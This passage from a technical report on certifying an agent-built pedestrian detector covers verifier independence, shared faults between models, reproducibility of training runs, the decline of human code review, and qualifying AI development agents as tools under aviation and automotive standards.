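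Common ways of making a model more thorough didn't close the gap. When told to question and revise its own work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but caught fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Statement coverage was above 95% for most combinations of model and method, so an assessor who looked only at coverage would have seen little difference between them. Once the model could see the code, the task description hardly affected the result.

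Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had eleven models write tests for 318 Java methods from open-source projects, working from either a version with a real bug or the corrected version. Of the tests written from buggy code, 3.84% asserted the bug, meaning that they passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one, while 2.98% exposed it. Of the tests written from corrected code, 0.46% asserted the bug and 8.51% exposed it. The models that wrote the highest share of bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to be misled most often by buggy code (a correlation of 0.72).

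The bugs already existed in those projects, so the models' own misconceptions can't have caused them. The bugs misled the models because the models had read the code. A verifier can therefore share a developer's error either by reading the developer's code and explanations or by having the same misconceptions. Keeping the code and explanations away from the verifier prevents the first kind of error, and gives roughly the improvement from 14% to 25%, but it can't remove misconceptions that both agents bring to the task.

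Tests that treat a bug as correct behaviour also do harm later, because an engineer who fixes the bug sees a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), language models wrote tests for 145 accepted changes to three large scientific and data-analysis libraries. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced a bug, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed one.

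### Remedies and their limits

In the example with 100 faults, if a remedy gives the verifier a correct view of a share *r* of the 40 shared faults, 46 − 36*r* faults still get through, because the verifier misses 10% of the faults it now views correctly. That leaves 28 faults at *r* = 0.5 and 10 at *r* = 1.

| Remedy | Shared faults it can reach | What can still go wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|
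| Another developer's model | Perhaps half, if results on multiple-choice questions carry over | Errors common to most language models |
| Human-written test criteria | Those where a person wrote down the right expected result | The people's own blind spots |
| Simulation | Those that change the outcome of a simulated scene | The simulator's assumptions and the choice of scenes |
| Physical tests | Those that change what the car does in the tested scenes | The choice of scenes |
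| Formal verification | Every fault that violates the stated property | A misreading in the property itself |

#### Another developer's model

The estimate of a half is generous because it compares Tieman and Markou's least similar pairs with their most similar ones. A team that switches to another company's model may get a result anywhere between the two. Kim and colleagues found only small differences between same-company pairs and other pairs, which suggests that the company is a poor guide to how similar two models are. The team should test both models on known faults and choose a verifier that misses different faults from the developer model, even if another candidate has a slightly better overall score.

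This remedy takes the least effort because the verifier can stay automated. It suits low-criticality components and can serve as an extra check on critical ones.

#### Test criteria written by people

An agent can write test code quickly, so people should spend their time deciding which results are correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving models a written description of the intended behaviour improved the tests somewhat, but people still had to check the expected results. Zhao and colleagues found a similar modest gain when a model summarised what the code was meant to do and then wrote tests from the summary alone. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. Most of the gain disappeared when the model was given the code along with the summary.

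For the detector, an engineer could write that the 5 pixels apply to the edge nearest the road, and measure the error by hand on 20 images. The engineer has to do this before reading the agent's version. An agent that had assumed the centre would immediately fail on those 20 images. In the example, if the criteria correct 30 of the 40 shared faults, 19 faults get through. Ten of these are shared faults that come from misconceptions nobody thought to write a criterion for.

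#### Simulation and physical tests

The position of a dummy on a test track doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the requirement. If the car's estimate of that position is off by half a metre, a tape measure shows the error, whichever model wrote the software. Physical tests can therefore find faults shared by the building and testing models that no document review would reveal, but only in the scenes that somebody sets up. A team can run a few hundred scenes, and if an agent from the developer's model family chooses them, it may leave out the same situations that the training data lacks.

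Simulation covers far more scenes but brings back some of the dependence, especially if the same agent writes the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often handle sensor noise, such as reflections in lidar (laser ranging), badly, and that changes in friction as parts wear are very difficult to simulate. They recommend testing such properties on real hardware. A sensible approach for the detector is to simulate thousands of scenes and repeat a sample on the track, including scenes chosen by somebody who hasn't seen the agent's list.

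#### Formal verification

Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then be between 0.5 and 1.1. A program can repeat this arithmetic for every neuron, layer by layer, to find limits on the network's output.

In a deep network the limits soon become too wide to prove anything, so the prover cuts the input range into smaller pieces and calculates limits for each. Finding cuts that work can take a lot of searching, which an agent can do by any method. The checker only has to confirm that the pieces cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is right, with every limit rounded outwards. It can be short enough for an engineer to read in full. If the agent makes a mistake or cheats, the check fails, so it matters much less which agent did the search.

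The method has worked on small networks. Hawkins and colleagues cite a version of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. Researchers used solvers to verify that its alerting regions were uniform and contained no inconsistent alerts. The ACAS Xu network takes a handful of numbers as input, while the detector takes a whole image.

If an agent misreads the 5-pixel limit as applying to the centre of the box, it will state the wrong property, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. AMLAS therefore requires an explicit justification that the formal property represents the safety requirement, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that the translation may need significant domain expertise. The applicant must also show that the mathematical model used in the proof behaves like the real network, a claim (G5.8) that the guidance leaves undeveloped. People should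 write or review the property, but an agent can write the proof.

### Claim G5.2 rewritten

AMLAS's claim G5.2 is that verification was independent of development, and its evidence is the verification log. For two copies of one model, the log can truthfully record separate accounts and separate instructions while the verifier misses 46 faults in every 100. The claim needs a part that would fail in that case:

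*For each machine-learning safety requirement, the verifier had no access to the developer's work beyond the model under test, took its expected results from a source outside the developer's model family, and shares at most a stated fraction* s *of the developer's faults.*

| Part of the claim | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Number of the developer's files, messages and explanations that the verifier opened, which should be zero | Access records |
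| Expected results | Share of requirements for which a person, a physical measurement or a checked proof fixed the right answer | Dated criteria, measurements, proofs with their reviewed properties |
| Shared faults | Upper 95% confidence limit on *s* | Trial on known faults |

The team can estimate *s* before the project starts, by adapting the method that Konstantinou and colleagues used to collect faulty programs:

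1. Give the developer agent tasks with known answers that resemble the real work, such as writing scoring scripts, labelling rules and lists of test scenes. Keep the attempts that contain faults.
2. Collect faulty attempts at the same tasks from people or unrelated models, and match them for difficulty.
3. Have the verifier test both sets without telling it where each attempt came from.
4. Compare the share it misses among the developer's faults, *m*₁, with the share it misses among the others, *m*₀.

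The fraction is then

*s* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀)

In the example, *m*₁ is 0.46 and *m*₀ is 0.10, so *s* = 0.40. With 100 faults of each kind, the 95% interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.52. Showing that *s* is below 0.1 takes at least 60 faults of each kind, even when the verifier shares no misconceptions with the developer and misses 10% of each set.

Matching for difficulty matters because of Knight and Leveson's finding. If the developer's faults are harder to spot, *s* will look high for any verifier. A team could rate difficulty as Konstantinou and colleagues did, by the share of reference tests that each faulty program failed.

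The estimate applies only to the versions and set-up the team tested. Tieman and Markou argue for comparing complete configurations of agents, including their instructions, memory and tools, so a new model version or a changed prompt calls for a new trial. The estimate also leaves out any misconception that none of the tasks touches.

No standard sets a limit for *s*. A team could scale the limit to criticality, as AMLAS does with independence, and accept an *s* of 0.2 for a detector backed up by radar. For a detector without that backup, it might require 0.1 and a physical test of every requirement that can be tested that way.

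### Human teams also share blind spots

A manufacturer could object that nobody has ever asked human verifiers for such a number. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were human, and their programs also failed on the same inputs. Engineers at one company have often taken similar courses, read the same standards and attended the meeting where someone first misread a requirement. Having a different person verify the work was always an indirect way of getting different errors.

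AI verifiers may also be better testers than people. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with access to relevant project material detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python software, while the existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the human tests were general-purpose and the study looked at regression testing at the time a bug is fixed. Still, skill can make up for shared misconceptions. A person who shares the developer's misconceptions about only 10 of 100 faults, but misses 40% of the rest, lets 46 through, as the AI verifier does in the example.

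The objection is therefore a good reason to measure human verifiers in the same way, but it doesn't justify skipping the measurement for agents or using two copies of one model. Suppose a person catches only 54% of the faults, no more than the AI verifier, but misses them at random. If she checks the work after the AI verifier, about 21 faults get past both, compared with about 41 if a second copy of the model does the second check.

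There is some evidence that people differ from one another more than models do. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. But creative tasks are very different from verification, and nobody seems to have compared *s* for pairs of engineers with *s* for pairs of agents. A popular model's misconception can also spread more widely than an engineering team's, entering the pedestrian detectors of several manufacturers in the same year rather than only the products one team works on.

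Agents are at least easier to measure than engineers. An engineer would need 60 hours to test 120 faulty attempts at half an hour each, and would remember many of them the next time. An agent can repeat the trial from a clean start whenever its version changes.

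## Configuration management and reproducibility of agent-run training

An agent will probably not build exactly the same pedestrian detector twice. To show an assessor how the released version was built, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent repeating its work. People don't repeat their work exactly either, and engineers have long used configuration management to deal with that.

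### Configuration management in certification

Configuration management starts with configuration items, meaning anything whose version matters, such as a source file, a data set or a compiler. The team gives each item an identifier and then fixes a baseline, a named set of versions that belong together. Any later change goes through change control, in which somebody proposes the change, others assess its effects and approve or reject it, and the team repeats the tests it affects. Years later, a different team should be able to retrieve the baseline, rebuild the product and get the same one that is in service.

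EASA's objective CM-01 applies these principles to a machine-learning component and adds problem reporting and a retention period for the archive. The means of compliance lists the collected data, the three data sets used for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data. Under LM-02, the applicant also identifies the training environment and settings. An applicant who starts from a network trained by someone else must take particular care with its version and documentation.

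CM-01 does not name the training code, the weights, or the prompts and transcript of an agent that wrote the code. Its general wording surely covers the code and the weights, but it is less clear whether it covers the prompts and transcript. An applicant can resolve this by listing all of them as configuration items in its plan under DA-01.

EASA uses "reproducibility" in two senses. In CM-01 it is a principle of configuration management, the ability to rebuild from stored items. In LM-07 it concerns variance, which the applicant controls by choosing a model family that isn't too complex. Neither objective specifies whether a second training run must produce identical weights.

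### Three things a team might reproduce

| What the team reproduces | What can prevent it | What success is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights, bit for bit | Random seeds, data order, parallel hardware, software versions | The released weights came from the recorded data and code |
| An equivalent model from the same frozen pipeline | Unrecorded steps, live services, large differences between runs | The result didn't depend on one lucky run |
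| The same decisions by the agent | Random sampling, server load, changes to a hosted model | Very little about the detector |

#### The same weights

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, order the images, and alter them slightly, for example by flipping or cropping. Each of these has its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) varied the three seeds separately. With all three fixed, every run produced the same network. When training was long enough, varying any one of them produced as much variation in accuracy as varying all three. A team that records only two of the seeds can therefore expect almost as much variation between reruns as if it had recorded none.

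Fixing the random seed may not be enough to make training reproducible on parallel hardware. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among many cores, and the last digit of the result can change if the cores finish in a different order. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained an image network 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 74% as large with one seed as with different seeds. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) also found considerable variation with a fixed seed in one of its benchmark tasks. It lists causes including software that chooses its algorithms by timing them on the hardware, and large jobs in which updates from different machines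 arrive in varying order.

These tiny differences grow during training. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, describe earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent substantially changed performance.

Newer software can remove much of this variation. Coakley and Gundersen used settings that force the training software PyTorch to choose deterministic operations and to stop with an error where none exists. They also ran everything in fixed software containers on one type of GPU. To check the result, they trained for one pass through the data on different machines with the same seed and compared the accuracies. Comparing hashes of the weights would have been a stricter check, because different networks can have the same accuracy. (A hash is the digital fingerprint that the custodian uses for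 the verification images.)

Bit-for-bit retraining of the detector is useful for proving where the released weights came from. The team doesn't need it to recover the weights, because it can archive the file. If the frozen data and code produce a file with the same hash as the one in the car, the released weights did not come from a run on some other folder of images. This check is valuable when an agent has wide access to the disk. The team should retrain soon after release, because the same type of GPU may be hard to find in 15 years.

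#### An equivalent model

If the weights differ, the team can still ask whether the pipeline reliably produces a good enough detector. Coakley and Gundersen trained each of their image classifiers 100 times, changing only the seed.

| Network and task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 0.17 points | 1.03 points |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 points | 3.19 points |
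| ResNet101, photographs of flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 points | 9.02 points |
| ViT-B-16, already trained on other images, photographs of flowers | 99.56% | 0.18 points | 0.88 points |

ResNet110 and ResNet56 differ mainly in depth, yet the standard deviation of accuracy is more than three times as large for ResNet56, the shallower network. Across the image tasks, neither a network's size nor its mean accuracy reliably predicted its spread, so a team has to measure the spread of its own pipeline, using full-length training runs. For the smaller ResNet20, the gap between best and worst was 11 points after ten passes through the data and 1.2 points after 200.

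These figures cover only the effect of seeds when hardware and software are fixed. Coakley and Gundersen cite work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software factors alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and the accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. A team that moves its pipeline to new machines therefore has to measure the spread again, both overall and for each group of pedestrians.

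Networks with equal scores can also behave differently. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, pairs of networks trained with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of their predictions. Two retrained detectors with the same accuracy that disagreed as often would give different answers on about 1,275 of 15,000 images. The first detector's errors, recorded in AMLAS's erroneous behaviour log, would be a poor guide to the second's, so a retrained detector needs its own verification before it goes into a car.

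A pipeline can also depend on something outside the baseline. An agent's script might download the newest version of a library on each run, or send images to a hosted language model for labelling. The same script could then do something different next year. The remedy is to store the library and the finished labels as configuration items.

#### The same decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. When its temperature setting is zero, it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. msuiche's blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102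 tokens and then diverged.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes nondeterministic output mainly to varying server load, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Servers process requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service, and a different batch size changes the order of the arithmetic. The rounding error can then change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Many people blame the GPU's parallel arithmetic, but the post tests part of this explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results are bit-for-bit identical.

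An agent makes many requests, and each depends on what came before. If it makes 500, and each has a 0.5% chance of coming out differently enough to change the next experiment, the chance that a second run departs from the first is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

A team that runs an open model on its own servers can prevent most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives repeatable answers with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. A team that rents a hosted model controls neither the batches nor the model. The provider can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the surrounding software, perhaps without changing the product's name. Even a perfectly repeatable model would act differently if a web page it consulted had changed.

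A safety case for the detector doesn't require the team to reproduce the agent's decisions. The car contains the result of those decisions, and the team can keep that result even if it can't reproduce them.

### Freezing what the agent wrote

In practice, the team can treat the agent as the author of its code, settings and data-handling rules. Certification requires an engineer's program, with its requirements and reviews, in a form that others can rebuild after she has left, but it doesn't require her to write the same program twice. Likewise, the team freezes the agent's code, settings and rules, then shows that they produce an adequate detector without the agent. This doesn't establish whether the agent's recorded reasons were its real ones, or how far anyone can trust it as a tool.

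The approach works only if no decision in the pipeline still depends on the agent. If the agent stopped training when the loss "looked settled", somebody has to replace that judgement with a written rule, such as stopping after five passes without improvement.

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Go back to the images as the team collected them, and include every script that filtered, altered or labelled them.
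2. Copy the pipeline to a clean machine that has no internet connection and no access for the agent.
3. Hash the data, the code, the software environment, any pretrained network and the released weights. Record the GPU type and driver version too. Together these form the baseline.
4. Store the agent's exact version and settings, the software that ran it, its prompts, its permissions and its full transcript.
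5. Retrain once with the original seeds and compare the hash of the weights with the released file.
6. Choose new seeds in advance and retrain several times at full length.
7. Have the custodian score the retrained detectors on the hidden images, once the released detector has passed and before those images are retired.
8. Compare the spread with the safety margin, and add the results to the baseline.

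Step 1 guards against a mistake that the other steps can't detect. Suppose the agent dropped every image with a blurred pedestrian before the team froze the data. All the retrained detectors would have the same weakness, and their scores could still agree closely. CM-01's means of compliance helps here because it covers the collected data and the transformation tools as well as the finished data sets.

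In step 7, the team scores the other detectors only after fixing the one to be released, so those scores can't influence which detector goes into the car. If the team chose the detector with the best score instead, it would be selecting on the verification data.

#### Five retraining runs of the detector

The released detector scored 0.941 on the 15,000 hidden images. Suppose, as an invented example, that five retrained versions score 0.938, 0.942, 0.940, 0.936 and 0.944. Their mean is 0.940, which leaves a margin of 0.010 above the required 0.93. Their standard deviation *s* is 0.0032, so the margin is about three standard deviations.

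From *n* runs with mean *m*, the score that one further run should exceed with 95% probability is

*m* − *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* allows for the small number of runs and is 2.13 for five. The result is 0.933, which is above the requirement. For 99% probability, *t* is 3.75 and the result is 0.927, which isn't. So five runs support the claim that the pipeline will meet the requirement about 19 times in 20, and no more than that.

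The formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which five runs are too few to test. Five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.0019 to 0.0091. At the upper end, about 14% of retrained detectors would score below 0.93. Coakley and Gundersen warn that the usual three to ten runs can mislead people about rare bad results. Five of their 100 ResNet56 runs were unusually poor outliers. If one run in 20 is bad, a set of five will contain no bad run 77% of the time, and the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is few compared with the 1,000 candidates trained in the search, though each retraining has to run to the end.

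The claim that the released detector reaches 0.93 depends on its own hidden test, and a wide spread in scores across runs doesn't make its weights worse. The spread matters when somebody has to retrain, perhaps because the manufacturer has changed the camera. It also helps identify a suspicious release. If the released detector had scored 0.952 while the five others stayed between 0.936 and 0.944, the team would have to ask whether luck, leaked images or an unrecorded step had raised its score.

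Overall accuracy can also hide the spread for a small group. If 2% of the images show wheelchair users, a retrained detector that finds 60% of them instead of 90% loses only 0.6 points of overall accuracy, which is within two standard deviations of the mean. The custodian should report the spread for each group in the hazard analysis, and the team should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept.

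### When the agent no longer exists

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from some of its products in October 2026, the same year Wu and colleagues tested it on hazard analyses for cars. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so the operator of a cockpit system built with a hosted model should expect assessors to ask about an agent that nobody can run any more.

An accident investigator in 2046 could examine the exact detector from its archived weights, provided somebody can still run them. Checking whether the stored pipeline really produces such a detector would be harder, because the software environment may not start on new machines and the old GPUs may be gone. The team would have to move the pipeline to new hardware, retrain several times and compare the scores with the stored ones. Doing this every few years, while the old and new machines both work, is easier than doing it once after 20 years.

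She might also ask why the agent chose a particular network. She can read what the agent wrote in the transcript at the time, but nobody can question it further. This matters less than it seems, because a second run of the same agent would probably have made different choices. Human engineers also retire, and few would remember why they chose a learning rate 20 years earlier. However, they usually leave behind colleagues who worked with them, whereas all copies of a model become unavailable when it is retired.

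The team can't test an agent after it is retired. The trial on known faults, which estimates how many errors a building agent and a testing agent share, needs both agents to be available. Testing whether a fresh copy of an agent can follow the logged rationale also requires that agent to be available. The team should finish these tests before release and store the results with the baseline. If a problem report arrives after retirement, a different agent or an engineer will have to repair code they didn't write. Change control requires the same checks for that repair as for any other change, including a new set of retraining runs.

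An applicant could avoid part of the problem by choosing an open model and archiving its hashed weights with the serving software. An investigator could then put new questions to the old agent and, if serving is deterministic, replay its answers to stored inputs. The applicant may have to accept a weaker agent, though. For the detector, the frozen pipeline supplies most of what an assessor needs, so reproducibility alone hardly justifies an open model. The case is stronger if the agent also produced evidence that retraining can't check, such as the hazard list. EASA includes a retention period among its principles under CM-01 but doesn't set its length, so an applicant would do well to agree on one before choosing the agent.

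### Full records and too few reviewers

Agents can leave much fuller records than people. A transcript can contain every command, opened file and failed experiment, with timestamps. Engineers write down what seems important, often afterwards, and even the published papers that Li and Talwalkar examined omitted details needed to reproduce the results exactly. This is a reason to think agent-run development makes the assessor's work easier.

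The opposing view is that nobody will read the records. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software, where colleagues review each proposed set of changes, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer-support software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

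| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss many defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and would miss the kind that matters most for the detector. Users of customer-support software complain when a feature breaks, whereas a bad rule about blurred pedestrians would stay in place until the detector missed one.

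The company had no certification authority to satisfy, so an aviation team with mandatory reviews might resist the pressure better. But the pattern isn't limited to one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and people who did take part often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, although He and colleagues saw no increase in rounds at their company. AI reviewers may not solve the problem. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

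A long record may also lead reviewers to rely on the agent's own summary. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the descriptions agents write for their changes are associated with how much reviewers engage and whether they accept the change. This association may exist only because good code tends to come with clear descriptions. But an assessor who reads the agent's two-page account of a 60-day search is relying on the agent to have mentioned what went wrong.

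Freezing the pipeline lets a team use the full record without reading all of it. Once the pipeline retrains without the agent, the trained weights depend only on what is in the baseline, so reviewers can concentrate on that. Suppose the frozen pipeline has 2,000 lines of code and 40 settings and data rules. At 200 lines an hour and 15 minutes for each setting or rule, a reviewer needs 20 hours, compared with 200 hours for the agent's 2,400 log entries.

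The transcript still matters for things that the frozen pipeline doesn't show, such as how many candidates the agent tried, which files it opened and whether it changed the scoring script. Programs outside the agent's control can record most of these, and a script can count them. A person can check the rest by reading a random sample of entries. Reading a hundred takes a little over eight hours. If 5% of the 2,400 entries contain an unreported problem, the chance that the sample misses all of them is under 1%. If only 1% do, the chance is about 36%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find problems that recur often, but it would probably miss a single bad decision.

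## Qualifying AI development agents as tools

Nobody will check everything an agent does while it builds the pedestrian detector. Safety standards already have a procedure, called tool qualification, for relying on a tool whose work nobody fully checks. The team shows that the tool is dependable enough for the job it takes over in a particular project. Engineers have long qualified code generators and test tools this way. Whether they can qualify an agent depends on its job and on how much of its output somebody verifies afterwards.

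### Criteria and levels in aviation

According to Rapita Systems, a testing company, DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool when they use it to meet an objective and nobody verifies its output. If engineers verify everything a code generator writes as they would a colleague's code, they don't have to qualify the generator. Otherwise they follow DO-330, a companion standard with its own objectives for tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-330.

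Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee behind the standard wanted to encourage the use of tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. In return, the applicant has to show that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what an error in it could do. LDRA sets out three criteria, which combine with the level of the airborne software to give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 (least demanding).

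| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant uses its result to drop or reduce other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error within its intended use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

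A compiler translates source code into the machine code that runs in the aircraft, so it falls under criterion 1. For level A software it would need TQL-1, which takes roughly as much work as the software itself. But applicants rarely qualify compilers, because testing the compiled program against its requirements also checks the compiler's output.

A test generator turns descriptions of test cases into procedures that a machine can run. It can't put an error into the aircraft, but it can leave one undetected, so Pothon places it under criterion 3. The applicant may then claim credit only for the objective that the test procedures are correct.

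Criterion 2 covers tools whose results the applicant uses for more than the check the tool performs. Suppose a tool proves that a program never divides by zero. If the applicant claims only that, the tool falls under criterion 3. If the applicant also cites the proof as a reason to skip some of the robustness tests, it falls under criterion 2. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and Pothon explains that a claim like this removes one of them.

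### Tool confidence in cars

The detector is part of a car, so its manufacturer would use ISO 26262, which combines two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce nor hide an error in a safety-related part, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if its confidence is medium and TD3 if it is low.

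| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the standard offers four methods: relying on confidence from earlier use, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, validating the tool by testing, and developing the tool to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool in a project at ASIL C or D, it recommends the last two most strongly.

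A compiler is TI2, but a team that thoroughly tests the compiled program can argue for TD1 and so for TCL1. A test generator is also TI2, because it might omit a test that would have exposed a fault. Its detection rating depends on whether anyone reviews the tests or measures their coverage.

### Where a development agent falls

Qualification applies to a particular use of a tool, so an agent that does six jobs needs a separate assessment for each. The table treats the detector as if it were airborne software at level C, because EASA initially excludes machine learning from levels A and B.

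| Agent's job | What an error could do | Criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the architecture | Put a weakness into the released network | 1 | TQL-3 |
| Write the training code | Put a weakness into the weights that the code produces | 1 | TQL-3 |
| Label training images | Teach the network something false | 1, on a cautious reading | TQL-3 |
| Label test images | Hide the detector's mistakes | 3 | TQL-5 |
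| Write and run tests | Miss a fault | 3 | TQL-5 |
| Run tests that the team cites as a reason for fewer road tests | Miss a fault that the road tests would have caught | 2 | TQL-5 |

The jobs under criterion 1 take some interpretation, because neither the training code nor the labels go into the aircraft. The weights do, and the training code is the tool that produces them, so criterion 1 applies to it. Under DO-330, a tool that can introduce errors into another tool's output gets the same level as the other tool, so an agent that writes the training code would also need TQL-3. Labels are data, not tools, so the rule doesn't strictly cover them, but a wrong label can affect the weights just as a wrong line of code can.

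Under ISO 26262, all six jobs are TI2, so the tool confidence level depends on which errors the team would detect. The ratings below are judgements about the detector and assume that a custodian scores it on hidden images.

| Possible error by the agent | What would expose it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A learning rate that is far too high | A low score on the hidden images | TD1 |
| A scoring script that skips night images | The custodian's own scoring program | TD1 |
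| A rule that drops every blurred pedestrian | A reviewer reading the data scripts, or enough blurred people in the hidden images | TD2 |
| An architecture that does badly on wheelchair users | Nothing, if the custodian reports only overall accuracy | TD3 |

The error that is hardest to detect determines the level, so this agent is at TCL3. The team can improve the level without changing the agent. If the custodian scores wheelchair users separately, a detector that often misses them is immediately obvious. The last rating then improves to at least TD2, and the agent moves to TCL2. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises companies to determine the level for every AI workflow and not to assume TCL1.

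Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, apply this classification to a tool at their employer, Nvidia, that uses a language model to review software requirements for the DriveOS platform. They divide the tool into eight processing phases, of which five are deterministic, two are mixed and one, the analysis itself, depends mainly on the language model. They rate the tool TI2, because it can influence safety-related requirements, and TD1. They therefore expect TCL1, but this is not an assessor's finding.

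The rating applies only if the tool can't edit requirements and nobody uses its findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Di Miscio and Saracino also tuned the tool to miss few defects, even though this causes more false alarms.

TD1 also depends on engineers continuing to read the requirements themselves. Suppose that, out of 100 faulty requirements, engineers alone would miss 15 and the tool alone would miss 30. If both check everything and their misses are unrelated, four or five faults go undetected. If the engineers start to read only what the tool flags, at least 30 go undetected, compared with 15 before the company had the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency among the risks, so a team that claims TD1 should keep measuring how many unflagged requirements people still read.

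### EASA's position of September 2026

In a paper for the September conference of Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. It wrote that an organisation relying on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers any approved organisation, including maintenance companies as well as designers, but has no legal force.

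The principle is close to DO-178C's, and some of an agent's output for the detector can meet it. An engineer not involved in the project can read all 2,000 lines of the frozen training pipeline. A second person can check the labels of all 15,000 hidden images in about 42 hours, at ten seconds each.

The trained network has too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions, and the detector's images are far larger. The hidden images support a claim about average accuracy but establish little about any particular scene. If "fully" means on every input, nobody can fully verify a trained network, and every agent that helped to shape one needs qualification.

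Nobody runs a compiled program on every input either, so a manufacturer could reasonably object that compilers would fail the same test. Engineers instead check compiled programs with tests against requirements and with structural coverage, but both are much weaker for a network. EASA notes in the same paper that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints an ISO/IEC technical report, lists the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictability among the problems of verifying AI. A network can therefore pass every test based on requirements and still behave in ways that nobody has examined.

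It is safest to read EASA's statement as applying to each output separately. An agent that wrote the training code can avoid qualification because a person can verify the code. An agent that chose the architecture probably needs qualification, at least if the applicant relies on its judgement for network behaviour that tests don't cover. EASA doesn't define "fully", so an applicant should agree on its meaning with the agency before development starts.

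#### Credit from the training environment

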